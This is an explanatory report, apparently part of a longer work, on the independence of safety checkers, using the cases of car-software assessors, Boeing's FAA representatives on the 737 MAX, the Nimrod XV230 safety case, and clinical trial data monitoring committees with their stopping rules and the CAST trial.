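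Assessors of cars also depend on less independent colleagues. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, describes three successive checks. Reviewers, who are typically other members of the project, examine individual documents and pieces of work. Auditors, who may come from the quality department, check whether the team followed the required processes. The assessor then judges whether the product is safe, typically relying on the reviewers' and auditors' results. Suppliers may also carry out limited assessments of their own components and pass the reports to the carmaker.

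According to ZVEI, the industry has no qualification scheme for assessors, and carmakers judge assessment companies by experience and reputation, neither requiring nor expecting accreditation. The standard isn't law, and a car can get regulatory approval without it. But in Germany a carmaker may have to pay damages if it can't prove that it used state-of-the-art methods, and most contracts for car electronics require the supplier to comply with the standard. ZVEI concludes that compliance is in effect necessary, though only a judge could decide whether it was necessary in a particular case.

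### Boeing's employees acting for the regulator

Aviation has gone further than the car industry in giving a company's own staff an official safety role. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, act on its behalf when Boeing seeks approval for an aircraft. They know the designs far better than a visiting official could, but they work for the company seeking approval.

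This arrangement was in use when the FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both aircraft, flight-control software called MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it used readings from only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

Boeing had surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the certification work. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, includes them. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. Participants mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and a "dual role", with the same people serving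 as both Boeing's technical experts and the FAA's representatives.

Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of employees surveyed understood the process for reporting undue pressure, and that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it. But employees can know how to file a complaint and still think it unwise to do so. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, so the agency evidently thought the matter was unresolved.

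The survey is evidence of the crudest failure of independence, deliberately softening or omitting findings. It measured perceptions, so it can't show how many findings changed. The committee also had more direct evidence. Business Jet Traveler reports that it documented several cases in which representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the MAX safer. In some instances, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes. The simultaneous reporting that the National Academies committee wanted for the Space Shuttle is meant to prevent this kind of failure to pass warnings on.

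Aircraft have their own certification rules, but the table in IEC 61508 suggests how far the arrangement fell short of what functional safety engineers expect. Under that table, a failure that could kill very many people would call for assessment by an independent organisation. An in-house body could qualify, but only if it had separate management and resources. Representatives who also served as Boeing's technical experts did not fully have either.

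Boeing needed more than greater distance from its checkers, because the FAA also failed, even though it was a government agency formally independent of the company. According to the committee's findings, as reported in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee called this regulatory capture, meaning that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

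The MAX also shows that a developer and its regulator can share a blind spot. The committee counted assumptions about pilots' reaction times among the faults in the aircraft's development, but federal guidelines also assumed that pilots would respond to the malfunction within four seconds. A checker who compared Boeing's work with those guidelines could approve it in good faith and still miss the danger. After the first crash, a draft from an internal FAA review found that Boeing's handling of MCAS complied with the regulations. That review, in January 2019, also gave the FAA its first full picture of how the software worked, so the agency had missed the danger partly because Boeing had not fully explained the software.

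### The Nimrod's independent adviser

The British military's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had both a manufacturer's review and an outside adviser, but neither caught a fatal flaw. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the causes, which he did in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

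Much of the blame fell on the aircraft's safety case, a document that is supposed to argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. British military regulations required one from September 2002. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the work was done between 2001 and 2005, with BAE Systems responsible for the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team responsible for the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acting as independent adviser. The safety case was the best opportunity to find serious design flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

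According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the leader of BAE's review did not disclose large gaps in the risk analysis, and another manager was prepared to let the customer be deliberately misled about how complete the work was. An independent adviser is supposed to catch this kind of concealment, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ's manager on the project had failed to provide any real independent assurance, and that QinetiQ shared the responsibility. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the complaint in Haddon-Cave's review that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

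The ministry's team also performed poorly. It put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without adequate supervision and did not read BAE's reports carefully. According to the same Parallel Project Training summary, it also failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case. So the project had an adviser that people could call independent, but nobody properly assigned to do that audit. IEC 61508 requires an assessment plan to name the assessors and specify their scope, resources, competence and level of independence. Such a plan would have exposed the gap if somebody had read it.

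A shared blind spot may also have contributed. In a passage that Human Factors 101 quotes, the review blamed complacency as well as incompetence for the state of the safety case. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* notes that the version of the Nimrod that crashed, the MR2, dated from 1979. Long service can make an aircraft seem safe, and anyone who already believes it is safe will tend to treat its safety case as paperwork, whichever company employs them. Haddon-Cave thought that a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

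QinetiQ also contributed to the failure through neglect, which can happen without a bribe, a friendship or a mistaken theory. An assessor can be separate from the developer in every way that a standard measures and still not do the work. IEC 61508 would have counted a separate company like QinetiQ as an independent organisation, the highest of its three types. The standard's requirements for competence and access help an assessor who wants to find problems, but they can't make an assessor curious enough to look.

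The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. In a December statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave particularly welcomed the ministry's decision to create an independent airworthiness authority under a senior officer. DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation, says the resulting Military Aviation Authority provides independent regulation, assurance and oversight for military flying. A permanent regulator has a clearer duty to check than an adviser whom a project team hires for one task. The ministry also agreed to change how it produced safety cases, because the new authority could have approved the old kind of document just as readily.

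## How do clinical trials keep a sponsor-paid committee independent?

A functional safety assessor can finish at least one assessment before anyone is exposed to the hazard. In a clinical trial, people are already taking the drug while evidence about its dangers comes in, so someone has to watch the results and be ready to warn of harm.

Large trials usually assign patients at random to the new treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, and often neither patients nor doctors know who got which. This blinding stops their expectations from affecting the results, but it can also hide harm. If a patient in a diabetes drug trial has a heart attack, the doctor can't tell from that one case whether the drug contributed, because diabetes itself raises the risk. A higher rate of heart attacks among patients on the drug would be a warning, but only someone who can compare the two groups would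 see it.

The sponsor knows the drug well and has a legal duty to monitor the trial, but it is a poor choice to review the results while the trial is running. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, explains why in the main American guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Trials can last for years, and sponsors often have good reasons to change them along the way, for instance by no longer enrolling one group of patients. If the sponsor already knows how the drug is doing in that group, nobody can measure how much this influenced the decision or correct for it statistically. Even an employee who keeps the results secret may reveal them through a facial expression.

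The sponsor runs the trial without seeing how the treatment groups compare. A data monitoring committee, whose members don't help run the trial, reviews that comparison.

### From government trials to company trials

Federal agencies were using such committees by the early 1960s, mainly in large trials of treatments meant to prolong life or prevent events such as heart attacks. In 1967, outside advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, proposed a formal version in the Greenberg Report. They thought interim monitoring was essential to keep participants safe. They wanted outside experts to review the results because people closely involved in designing and running a trial might not be fully objective about them.

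These trials were mostly publicly funded, so the advisers were probably less worried about profit than about researchers' attachment to their own work. Companies rarely used committees until the 1990s, when more companies were running trials that measured deaths and serious illness, sometimes jointly with government agencies that required a committee. Committees designed to guard against scientists' attachment to their trials then had to guard against sponsors' large financial stake in the result.

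The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulation, covered data monitoring committees in E9, its 1998 guideline on trial statistics. FDA issued its own guidance in 2006 and proposed a replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in February 2024. In July 2026 FDA still described the replacement as a draft that was not in effect, so the 2006 version remains official.

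Both texts are advice, and US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research that enrols patients without their consent. Funders can be stricter. Since 1998, NIH has had a monitoring policy for the trials it supports. It now wants to extend that policy to all the clinical research it supports, almost two-thirds of which is not trials, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Each study would need an approved monitoring plan proportionate to its risks. The proposal is open for comment until 6 January 2027.

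### Which trials have a committee

In 2006, the FDA advised sponsors to reserve committees for trials with unusually high stakes. It recommended one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. Other reasons to consider one include earlier signs that the treatment is toxic, an especially invasive procedure, and participants who are children, pregnant or terminally ill. Short trials of drugs that relieve symptoms generally don't need a committee, and neither do most early trials.

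A committee also needs time to act. A short trial could end before its members meet, so FDA suggests building in pauses for the committee to review the data from one group of participants before the next group enrols.

FDA's 2024 draft favours committees more than its earlier advice did. FDA now "strongly recommends" a committee if participants are at risk of serious illness or death, and adds that one can be useful where researchers have little experience with a type of treatment. *How to Run DMC?* (Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold, 2024), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the draft drops most of the earlier advice about when not to use a committee. Some sponsors now have a single committee oversee a drug's whole development programme.

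Like functional safety engineers, the FDA asks for more outside scrutiny when the hazard is greater, but its scale is simpler. For most low-risk trials, it accepts monitoring by the sponsor's own staff, perhaps with an outside adviser. Once the risk justifies a formal committee, it recommends much the same independence whether the trial tests a heart drug or a cancer drug.

### Who chooses the members

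The sponsor usually appoints the committee's members or leaves the choice to the trial's steering committee, which normally includes the sponsor's representatives. The sponsor often also picks the chair. There may be as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician who knows how to analyse results that are still accumulating. An ethicist may join if the risks are unusually high. The 2006 guidance also suggests including someone who has the disease, or a close relative. That member should not be in the trial, because knowing the results could affect whether they kept to the treatment.

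FDA wants some committee members to have served on one before, and considers this especially important for the chair. Experienced members are more likely to recognise a false alarm or a badly prepared report. But Inker (2026) says in *Data Safety Monitoring Boards and the Case for Publishing Negative Results* that there are few formal ways to learn the job, and that sponsors often look for people who have already done it. If sponsors keep choosing from the same small group, a member who wants another appointment has a reason not to seem difficult. In its 2024 draft guidance, FDA urges sponsors to consider what training members need before their first meeting, which could help more people qualify to serve.

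### What the charter settles in advance

The committee works under a written charter. Either side may draft it, but the other has to agree. FDA wants it in place before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols, because people who have not seen the results can't write the rules to suit them. The agency may also ask to see the charter in advance. Under the 2024 draft, a charter would cover at least:

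- how the sponsor selects members and checks them for conflicts of interest;
- when the committee meets, how many members must be present, and who else may attend each part of a meeting;
- which analyses the committee receives, who prepares them and who else may see them;
- how the sponsor, the doctors and the patients stay blinded;
- which recommendations the committee can make.

The committee should preferably first meet before the trial starts, so that members can comment on the trial's design, analysis plan and consent form. They also agree with the sponsor on how to handle early stopping, including any statistical thresholds. This gives the committee some technical independence, but less than an evaluator that designs its own tests has, because the sponsor or its steering committee usually proposes the methods.

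Unlike the 2006 guidance, the draft says the charter should include procedures for removing members or disbanding the committee, and for telling FDA when this happens and why. Without such a rule, a sponsor could quietly replace a member who asked awkward questions. Tobolowsky and colleagues see this and similar changes as signs that FDA may intend to become more involved in committees' work.

### Open and closed sessions

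At each review, the committee typically receives a report in two sections. The open section combines the data from all patients and covers how the trial is running, including how quickly patients are joining, how many have dropped out, and whether hospitals are sending their data on time. The closed section compares outcomes between the treatment groups.

Meetings are also split into open and closed sessions. The sponsor's staff, the trial's doctors and sometimes FDA officials can attend the open session, where they explain practical problems and tell the committee about relevant research elsewhere. Only the committee members and the statistician who prepared the closed section stay for the closed session. Afterwards the committee may meet the sponsor again to deliver its recommendation. The committee keeps separate minutes for the two sessions, and generally nobody outside it reads the closed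 minutes until the trial ends.

This arrangement lets the committee draw on the sponsor's knowledge while keeping the sponsor out of the deliberations. However, some sponsors send representatives to the closed session, which FDA advises against. When this happens, FDA recommends that the committee at least be able to finish its discussion with only its members in the room.

In 2006, FDA recommended against an even stricter precaution, in which the committee itself would know the two groups only as A and B. Supporters hoped this would make members more objective, but FDA objected that a recognisable side effect could reveal which group was taking the drug. Using different codes for harms and benefits would prevent this but stop the committee from weighing one against the other. Members also need to know which group is which because they should usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial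 for harm than for benefit. A common compromise is to print the report with codes and send members the key separately, so that a lost copy doesn't identify the groups.

A data monitoring committee is often the only body that can see a trial's harms and benefits together, so its mistakes are hard for anyone else to catch while the trial is running. The ethics boards that approve research at each hospital generally see no comparison between the treatment groups. A separate safety team may compare side effects to decide whether the sponsor should report them to FDA, but under the 2024 draft it should not see whether the drug is working. FDA staff generally stay blinded too, so that interim results can't sway them when a sponsor asks to change the trial.

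### The statistician who prepares the closed report

Whoever turns the raw data into the closed report sees the comparison before the committee does. Traditionally this was the trial's main statistician, who knows the study best but also advises the people running the trial. If they discuss changing the number of patients or the outcome they measure, the statistician may be the only person present who knows which choice would make the drug look better. The FDA thinks that knowing the results will influence the statistician's advice, even if the statistician doesn't reveal them.

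In 2006 the FDA offered two main solutions. A different statistician could prepare the closed reports, or the main statistician could prepare them and stop helping to manage the trial. The FDA thought the trial was probably best protected if the statistician worked outside the sponsor, but it allowed a sponsor employee to do the job under secure procedures. It acknowledged that the traditional arrangement had "worked well, for the most part", but gave no figures.

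FDA takes a firmer position in its 2024 draft. It says that trial integrity is best protected when the statistician who prepares and presents the analyses is independent of both the sponsor and the committee, and takes no part in discussions about changing the trial. This statistician has no vote. A separate statistician serves as a full member of the committee and can question the analyses.

One drawback of this separation is that an outside statistician may not know the trial well enough to notice oddities in the data, and FDA warns that they need enough time and access to learn it. They may also feel some of the same pressures as an employee if the sponsor pays them, as the 2006 guidance acknowledges. The committee's main protection is that it can ask for unplanned analyses, and the statistician should have the data to carry them out. Otherwise, whoever designed the standard report would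 largely decide which dangers the committee could see.

### What the sponsor may learn

Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue the study as designed, and the committee's report to the sponsor can consist of that recommendation alone. If the committee recommends a change, it should explain its reasons clearly but include only the data the sponsor needs to decide, because the trial may well continue.

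Sponsors sometimes want to know more for business reasons, such as deciding whether to build a factory or start another trial. FDA discourages this, but if the need is compelling, it advises the sponsor to put a written question to the committee, preferably one with a yes or no answer. At a public meeting, FDA (2001) gave the example of a sponsor that asks whether the trial has at least a 60% chance of success and gets an answer without seeing any of the underlying data. Only employees who need the answer should receive it, and they should then take no further part in managing the trial. The 2006 guidance recommends that sponsors speak to FDA before they approach the committee, but they don't need FDA's permission.

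Safety also overrides confidentiality. When doctors expect severe side effects in a trial, the sponsor may have to monitor unblinded safety data itself to protect participants. If a committee recommends a change because of serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must check whether it has to report the finding to FDA. The agency also asks sponsors to report every other safety recommendation, such as lowering the dose.

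Once the trial is over and secrecy is no longer needed to protect it, FDA may request the committee's records, including the minutes of its closed meetings, and the data behind each interim analysis. A committee that ignores a clear warning, or a sponsor that interferes, therefore risks FDA discovering it later, although FDA doesn't promise to read the records every time.

### Pay, shares and competing trials

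The sponsor may pay members for their work on the committee. FDA tries to limit their other ties, and its 2024 draft guidance sets stricter limits on several of these ties than its 2006 guidance does.

| Tie | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for serving on the committee | Accepted | Accepted |
| Other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor, such as paid consulting | Generally none | None |
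| Ongoing financial relationship with a direct competitor | No specific limit | None |
| Financial interest that the trial's outcome could substantially affect, such as a large shareholding | Sponsor assesses it; a serious conflict rules the person out | Sponsor assesses it; members should have no significant financial connection to the sponsor |
| Another role in running the trial | Generally none | None |
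| Strong views on the treatments under study | May be a reason not to appoint | Usually a reason not to appoint |
| Seat on the committee of a competing trial | Sponsor identifies and discloses it | Charter says how to identify and consider it |

The rule on other roles covers doctors who enrol patients in the trial. A doctor who knew that the drug seemed to be failing might recruit fewer patients or monitor them differently, even with no financial interest in the result.

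*How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, a note from another law firm, Hogan Lovells, highlights the draft's new rule on financial ties to competitors. An expert who consults for a rival company might gain if the trial failed, so the rule guards against bias in both directions. But it could have broad effects in rare diseases, where there are few experts and nearly all of them may work with one of the companies. The draft is also unclear about members who are paid to sit on a competitor's committee. The fee looks like a financial relationship with a competitor, yet under the draft, sponsors should consider such service case by case. Hayes (2024), in *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*, reports that stakeholders suggested changes on conflicts of interest, among other subjects.

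Both texts leave a good deal to the sponsor's judgement. They set no maximum fee and no limit on the value of shares a member may hold. They restrict "ongoing" relationships but impose no waiting period, so a member could finish a consulting contract with the sponsor just before joining or start one soon after the trial ends. The sponsor also vets the members. The 2006 guidance recommends that the sponsor tell all committee members about any conflict it considers too minor to disqualify someone, but doesn't recommend telling patients or the public. The people told about a member's conflict therefore have to work with that member, and may find it awkward to object.

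### Why FDA tolerates payment by the sponsor

The sponsor usually chooses the committee's members, defines their task and pays them, so FDA describes independence as a continuum and says that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor". It worries that defining independence too narrowly would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, many of whom have worked with companies in their field. It prefers to accept members who understand the drug and to limit how the sponsor can influence them.

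Much of the committee's independence comes from the information barrier. To pressure the committee, a sponsor would first have to know that bad news was coming, and during the trial it usually doesn't. By the time it hears a recommendation to stop, the members have reached their conclusion in private. The conflict-of-interest rules also keep the fee from being part of a larger business relationship that a member might fear losing.

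The sponsor also has its own reasons to respect the barrier. A company seeking approval for a drug needs FDA to believe its trial results, and the agency may be unable to interpret them if the company's managers have seen the interim data. FDA adds that staying blinded lets a sponsor change the trial in response to outside research without arousing suspicion, and may spare it legal trouble over trading in its shares. These incentives are strongest when a regulator will examine the trial closely, so they are weaker for a study the company never intends to submit.

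The safeguards do less to constrain the sponsor's choice of members. A sponsor can obey every rule on money and still appoint people it expects to be slow to raise an alarm. The rules also don't address blind spots that members share with the trial's designers. FDA warns against people with strong opinions about a treatment, but an assumption that every specialist in the field accepts would not look like a strong opinion. The 2006 guidance partly addresses this by recommending other kinds of scientist, such as toxicologists and epidemiologists, when a trial needs them.

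## What happens when a committee recommends stopping a trial?

According to FDA's 2006 guidance, a data monitoring committee is almost always advisory, and the sponsor decides whether to accept its recommendation to stop a trial. The agency will "rarely, if ever" tell the sponsor which decision to make. FDA's 2024 draft guidance also leaves the final decision with the sponsor.

Stopping a trial is the most drastic step a committee can recommend. The committee can also ask the sponsor to pause enrolment until a doubt is settled, lower the dose, exclude a type of patient who seems especially at risk, or tell participants about a new danger and ask for their consent again.

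Sponsors almost always accept the committee's recommendation, according to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides for statisticians. The slides give no figures. Refusals would be hard to count because committees make their recommendations in confidence, and outsiders may never hear about one that the sponsor rejected. But sponsors have strong reasons to comply.

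### What makes the advice hard to ignore

When a committee follows the monitoring plan and recommends stopping, a sponsor that refuses has to argue against a rule it accepted in advance and often proposed. The FDA typically asks for the final plan before interim monitoring begins, so the regulator also knows the rule.

The information barrier also makes it hard for the sponsor to dispute the recommendation. To argue in detail, the sponsor would have to ask for the interim results, which could compromise the trial as evidence for the FDA.

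Ethics boards add some pressure. Each board has to consider whether new information makes the trial unacceptable at its own hospital, and FDA says a board may act on a monitoring committee's recommendation. But one board can't end a trial that runs at fifty hospitals. Boards also usually learn of a recommendation from the sponsor or the trial's doctors, not from the committee.

Some trials require the people in charge to report when they reject a monitoring committee's advice. Under the bowel cancer trial protocol in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the steering committee makes the final decision, but it must send the monitoring committee's reports to the ethics committee and disclose any part of the advice it hasn't followed.

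FDA rarely takes sides between a sponsor and a committee, but its reporting rules can make a recommendation to stop harder to ignore. When a sponsor has to report to FDA that a committee has found serious harm, it must also tell all the doctors running the trial. If the sponsor then continued the trial, the agency it hopes will approve the drug would know about the finding, and the doctors could stop referring their patients.

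A sponsor that refused to stop would also create evidence against itself. FDA advises committees to write down their recommendations and reasons, and if a patient later died, the family's lawyers would want to see that document. Publication can also expose a refusal. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers explain their interim analyses and stopping rules. That may deter a sponsor that plans to publish, but readers learn of the problem only after the participants have taken the risk.

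### Why committees fix their thresholds in advance

Even if a drug does nothing, one group of patients will usually do a little better than the other by luck. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as real if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They often divide the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary by chance, to get a z-score. The 5% threshold corresponds to a z-score of 1.96 in either direction.

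That works for a single test at the end of the trial. A committee that applies it at every meeting has several chances to raise a false alarm. With two evenly spaced looks at the data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to 8.3%. With five looks it is 14.2%, and with ten it is 19.3%. Each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree, and the risk grows more slowly than it would if each look used only new patients. But a committee that kept looking for ever would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

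Statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary, a stricter threshold for each look that keeps the overall risk near 5%. The University of Washington slides compare three classic versions, each named after the people who proposed it. For a trial with five looks, the z-scores needed to stop are:

| Look | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
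| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 (final) | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| Overall chance of a false alarm | 14.2% | 5% | 5% | Just over 5% |

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary at each look is 4.56 divided by the square root of the look's number. At the first look, chance alone would produce a z-score that extreme only about five times in a million. By the last look, the threshold is close to the usual 1.96. Multiplying the z-score by the square root of the share of the data collected so far gives a number that behaves like a running total of the drug's advantage. Under O'Brien-Fleming, the trial stops at any look where that total reaches 2.04.

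An O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary makes it very hard to stop on early results, when there are few patients and the trial's staff may still be learning the procedures. It also requires few extra patients. In one example with four looks, a trial needs 168 patients in each group, compared with 165 if nobody looks before the end. A Pocock type needs 195, and Pocock himself recommends against using his method. Haybittle-Peto is simple but can produce odd results. For example, a z-score of 2.8 at the fourth look isn't enough to stop the trial, but if the score falls to 2.1 at the fifth, the trial counts as a success.

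A trial testing whether the drug AZT could stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies produced strong interim evidence. After 363 of the planned 636 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The z-score was 4.03, far above the 2.63 that the O'Brien-Fleming stopping rule would require at the third of five analyses, so the difference was unlikely to be due to luck.

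Committees can't always meet on an even schedule. Many trials now use an "alpha-spending function", which sets how much of the 5% risk of a false alarm the committee may use up by each stage. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* says a trial that specifies this function beforehand can later change the number and timing of its looks. But the calculation assumes that the timing doesn't depend on the results. If a committee called an extra meeting because the drug looked promising, the risk of a false alarm would be higher than planned.

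Even with stopping boundaries, a trial that stops early for benefit tends to exaggerate the benefit, because it is more likely to stop when chance has made the results look better. Had it continued, later patients would probably have pulled the estimate down. A trial can also stop for futility, when the results so far make success very unlikely. The main danger then is giving up on a drug that works.

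Setting the threshold in advance helps protect the committee from outside pressure as well as from being misled by chance results. The sponsor can't easily accuse the committee of inventing a standard to fit the data, and a committee that wanted to spare the sponsor would have to explain why it had ignored its own plan.

### Why harm needs less proof

A committee usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Doctors may give a new drug to thousands of people, so they need strong evidence that it works, and a trial that stops too soon for benefit may not provide it. They need much less evidence to avoid an unproven drug, and patients did not volunteer to help researchers prove beyond doubt that it was hurting them.

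*Perioperative oxygen fraction*, the plan for a trial of giving patients extra oxygen during abdominal surgery, required stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for harm. The committee could advise stopping for benefit if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than once in 1,000 trials. For harm, the limit was once in 100. The committee made its one planned check in January 2008, on 563 patients, and recommended that the trial continue.

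The looser standard isn't always right. If a drug seems to prolong life but may damage the heart, the committee might need a precise measure of the damage to judge whether the drug is still worth taking. Committees also compare many kinds of side effects, and some will look more common on the drug just by chance.

For such reasons, a boundary is only a guide for the committee. FDA expects sponsors to tell committees to use their own judgement. If a drug crosses the boundary for benefit while a new safety concern is emerging, the committee can advise the sponsor to continue the trial until the balance of benefit and risk is clearer. Stopping for benefit before the trial reaches the boundary is riskier, because the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds and the results may be hard to interpret.

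Trials differ in how much they leave to judgement. In the bowel cancer trial, the protocol ends the study after its first 80 patients if fewer than half of those on the experimental treatment complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* describes a trial of whether patients should restart drugs that prevent blood clots after a bleed in the brain. This trial leaves more to its committee's judgement. The committee looks for "proof beyond reasonable doubt", with a difference of three standard errors as a rough guide, and the evidence must also be strong enough to change how doctors treat patients.

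That last condition can put a committee in a painful position. In *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, an interview study with people who served on committees for trials in newborn intensive care, one member said nine out of ten trials were straightforward and the tenth was difficult. Members knew that an apparent effect could come and go as more data arrived. Another member recalled a large trial of streptokinase, a treatment for heart attacks, that many people had called unethical because earlier trials had already shown the drug worked. The member agreed that it worked but defended the trial, because doctors weren't using the drug and only a bigger study would persuade them. A committee that thinks this way may leave some patients on what it believes is the worse treatment in order to help many more outside the trial.

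### The heart-rhythm trial

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Regulators approved three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, because they suppressed the irregular beats, and most heart specialists believed the drugs also prevented deaths. In the 1980s, the US government's heart institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to test that belief.

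Some doctors believed in the drugs so strongly that they thought it unethical to give patients a placebo, and the trial had trouble recruiting. The investigators proposed a statistical test for benefit only. At its first meeting, in March 1987, the monitoring board asked for stricter proof of benefit, and it later added an equally strict boundary for harm. The board also chose to see the two groups only under coded names, a precaution that the FDA later advised against.

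In September 1988, the board saw that 3 of 576 patients in group X had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of 571 in group Y. The difference had a z-score of 3.43, above the 3.22 threshold in the plan the board had just approved, but no stopping boundary was formally in force yet. The board decided not to stop the trial, whichever group was on placebo, and did not ask for the code that identified the groups.

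The board had some reason to be cautious. The trial expected 425 such events and had recorded 22, and effects seen that early often shrink. The effect was smaller among the new events recorded by the next meeting, in April 1989, with 16 in group Y and 10 in group X. But the total was now 35 against 13, past the boundary for harm, and the board finally asked which group was which and learned that group Y was taking the drugs.

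According to the University of Washington slides, the board was shocked. It looked for an explanation other than harm from the drugs and found none. Tests had shown that the pills were labelled correctly, the two groups had been similar at the start, and the harm appeared across different kinds of patient. By 30 March, the trial had recruited 2,309 people, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). Encainide and flecainide seemed to be responsible, so the trial dropped both. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (about 8%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Patients had been in the trial for ten months on average.

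Moricizine still looked safe, so the trial continued with that drug alone. The organisers recruited sicker patients because they thought these patients had more to gain, and they required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. They also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment, when doctors were still adjusting the dose, in case the drug was killing people then. The board again chose to work with coded groups. By 31 July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks of treatment, against 3 on placebo, and the second trial ended as well.

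The board's advice changed medical practice. Flecainide now carries a prominent warning for patients who have had a heart attack and whose hearts pump weakly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* supports that warning but argues that doctors have extended CAST's findings to heart conditions the trial never studied.

The delay, however, came from the board. Its members would not have halted the trial in September 1988 even with the legal power to do so. The slides attribute the delay to the coded groups, because members who don't know which group is on the drug spend time considering both possibilities and fall back on what they already believe. CAST's board members were independent experts, but they shared their profession's faith in the drugs. The boundary for harm was useful because it gave them a preset standard that didn't depend on that faith.

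### The vaccine board's complaint

The dispute over AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine was about what the company told the public, not whether its trial should stop. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective in its American trial. The figure came from an interim analysis of 32,449 participants, 141 of whom had fallen ill with Covid-19, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*.

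The trial's monitoring board had seen newer results. Late that same day, it told AstraZeneca and two government agencies, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), that it was concerned about the announcement (Nordic Life Science, *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*). Early on Tuesday, NIAID said publicly that AstraZeneca may have used outdated information and given an "incomplete" view of how well the vaccine worked (Gale, 2021). It urged the company to review the data with the board.

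The board's letter to AstraZeneca soon reached *The New York Times*. According to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), the board put the vaccine's efficacy closer to 69–74%. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that AstraZeneca agreed that day to provide up-to-date figures.

The gap was modest, and the vaccine was useful even by the board's lower figure. But the company had announced its figure publicly before the board could object, and the board had no power to withdraw it. AstraZeneca acted within a day because the board could go directly to government agencies and one of them was willing to speak publicly. If the board had been able to write only to the company, the public might not have known that anyone disagreed.

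### When advice has been enough

The board's advice to stop worked in CAST under favourable conditions. The evidence came from a randomised comparison and had crossed a boundary the board had approved beforehand, which left little to dispute. The sponsor was a public body with no sales to protect. Doctors could also switch their patients to something else without waiting for a court or a regulator.

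In the vaccine case, the sponsor was a company with a commercial product, and the board's advice alone did not prevent a misleading announcement. The board prompted a correction because it could take its complaint to someone other than the sponsor. A committee that can't do this depends on the sponsor to pass on its warnings, even though the sponsor has a reason to withhold them.

An advisory committee has even less power when the sponsor wants to stop a trial and the committee wants it to continue. A company that loses interest in a drug for business reasons can end the trial, even if the committee thinks patients would benefit from the results. Regulators, ethics boards and courts mostly push sponsors towards caution, so they do little to keep a trial open.

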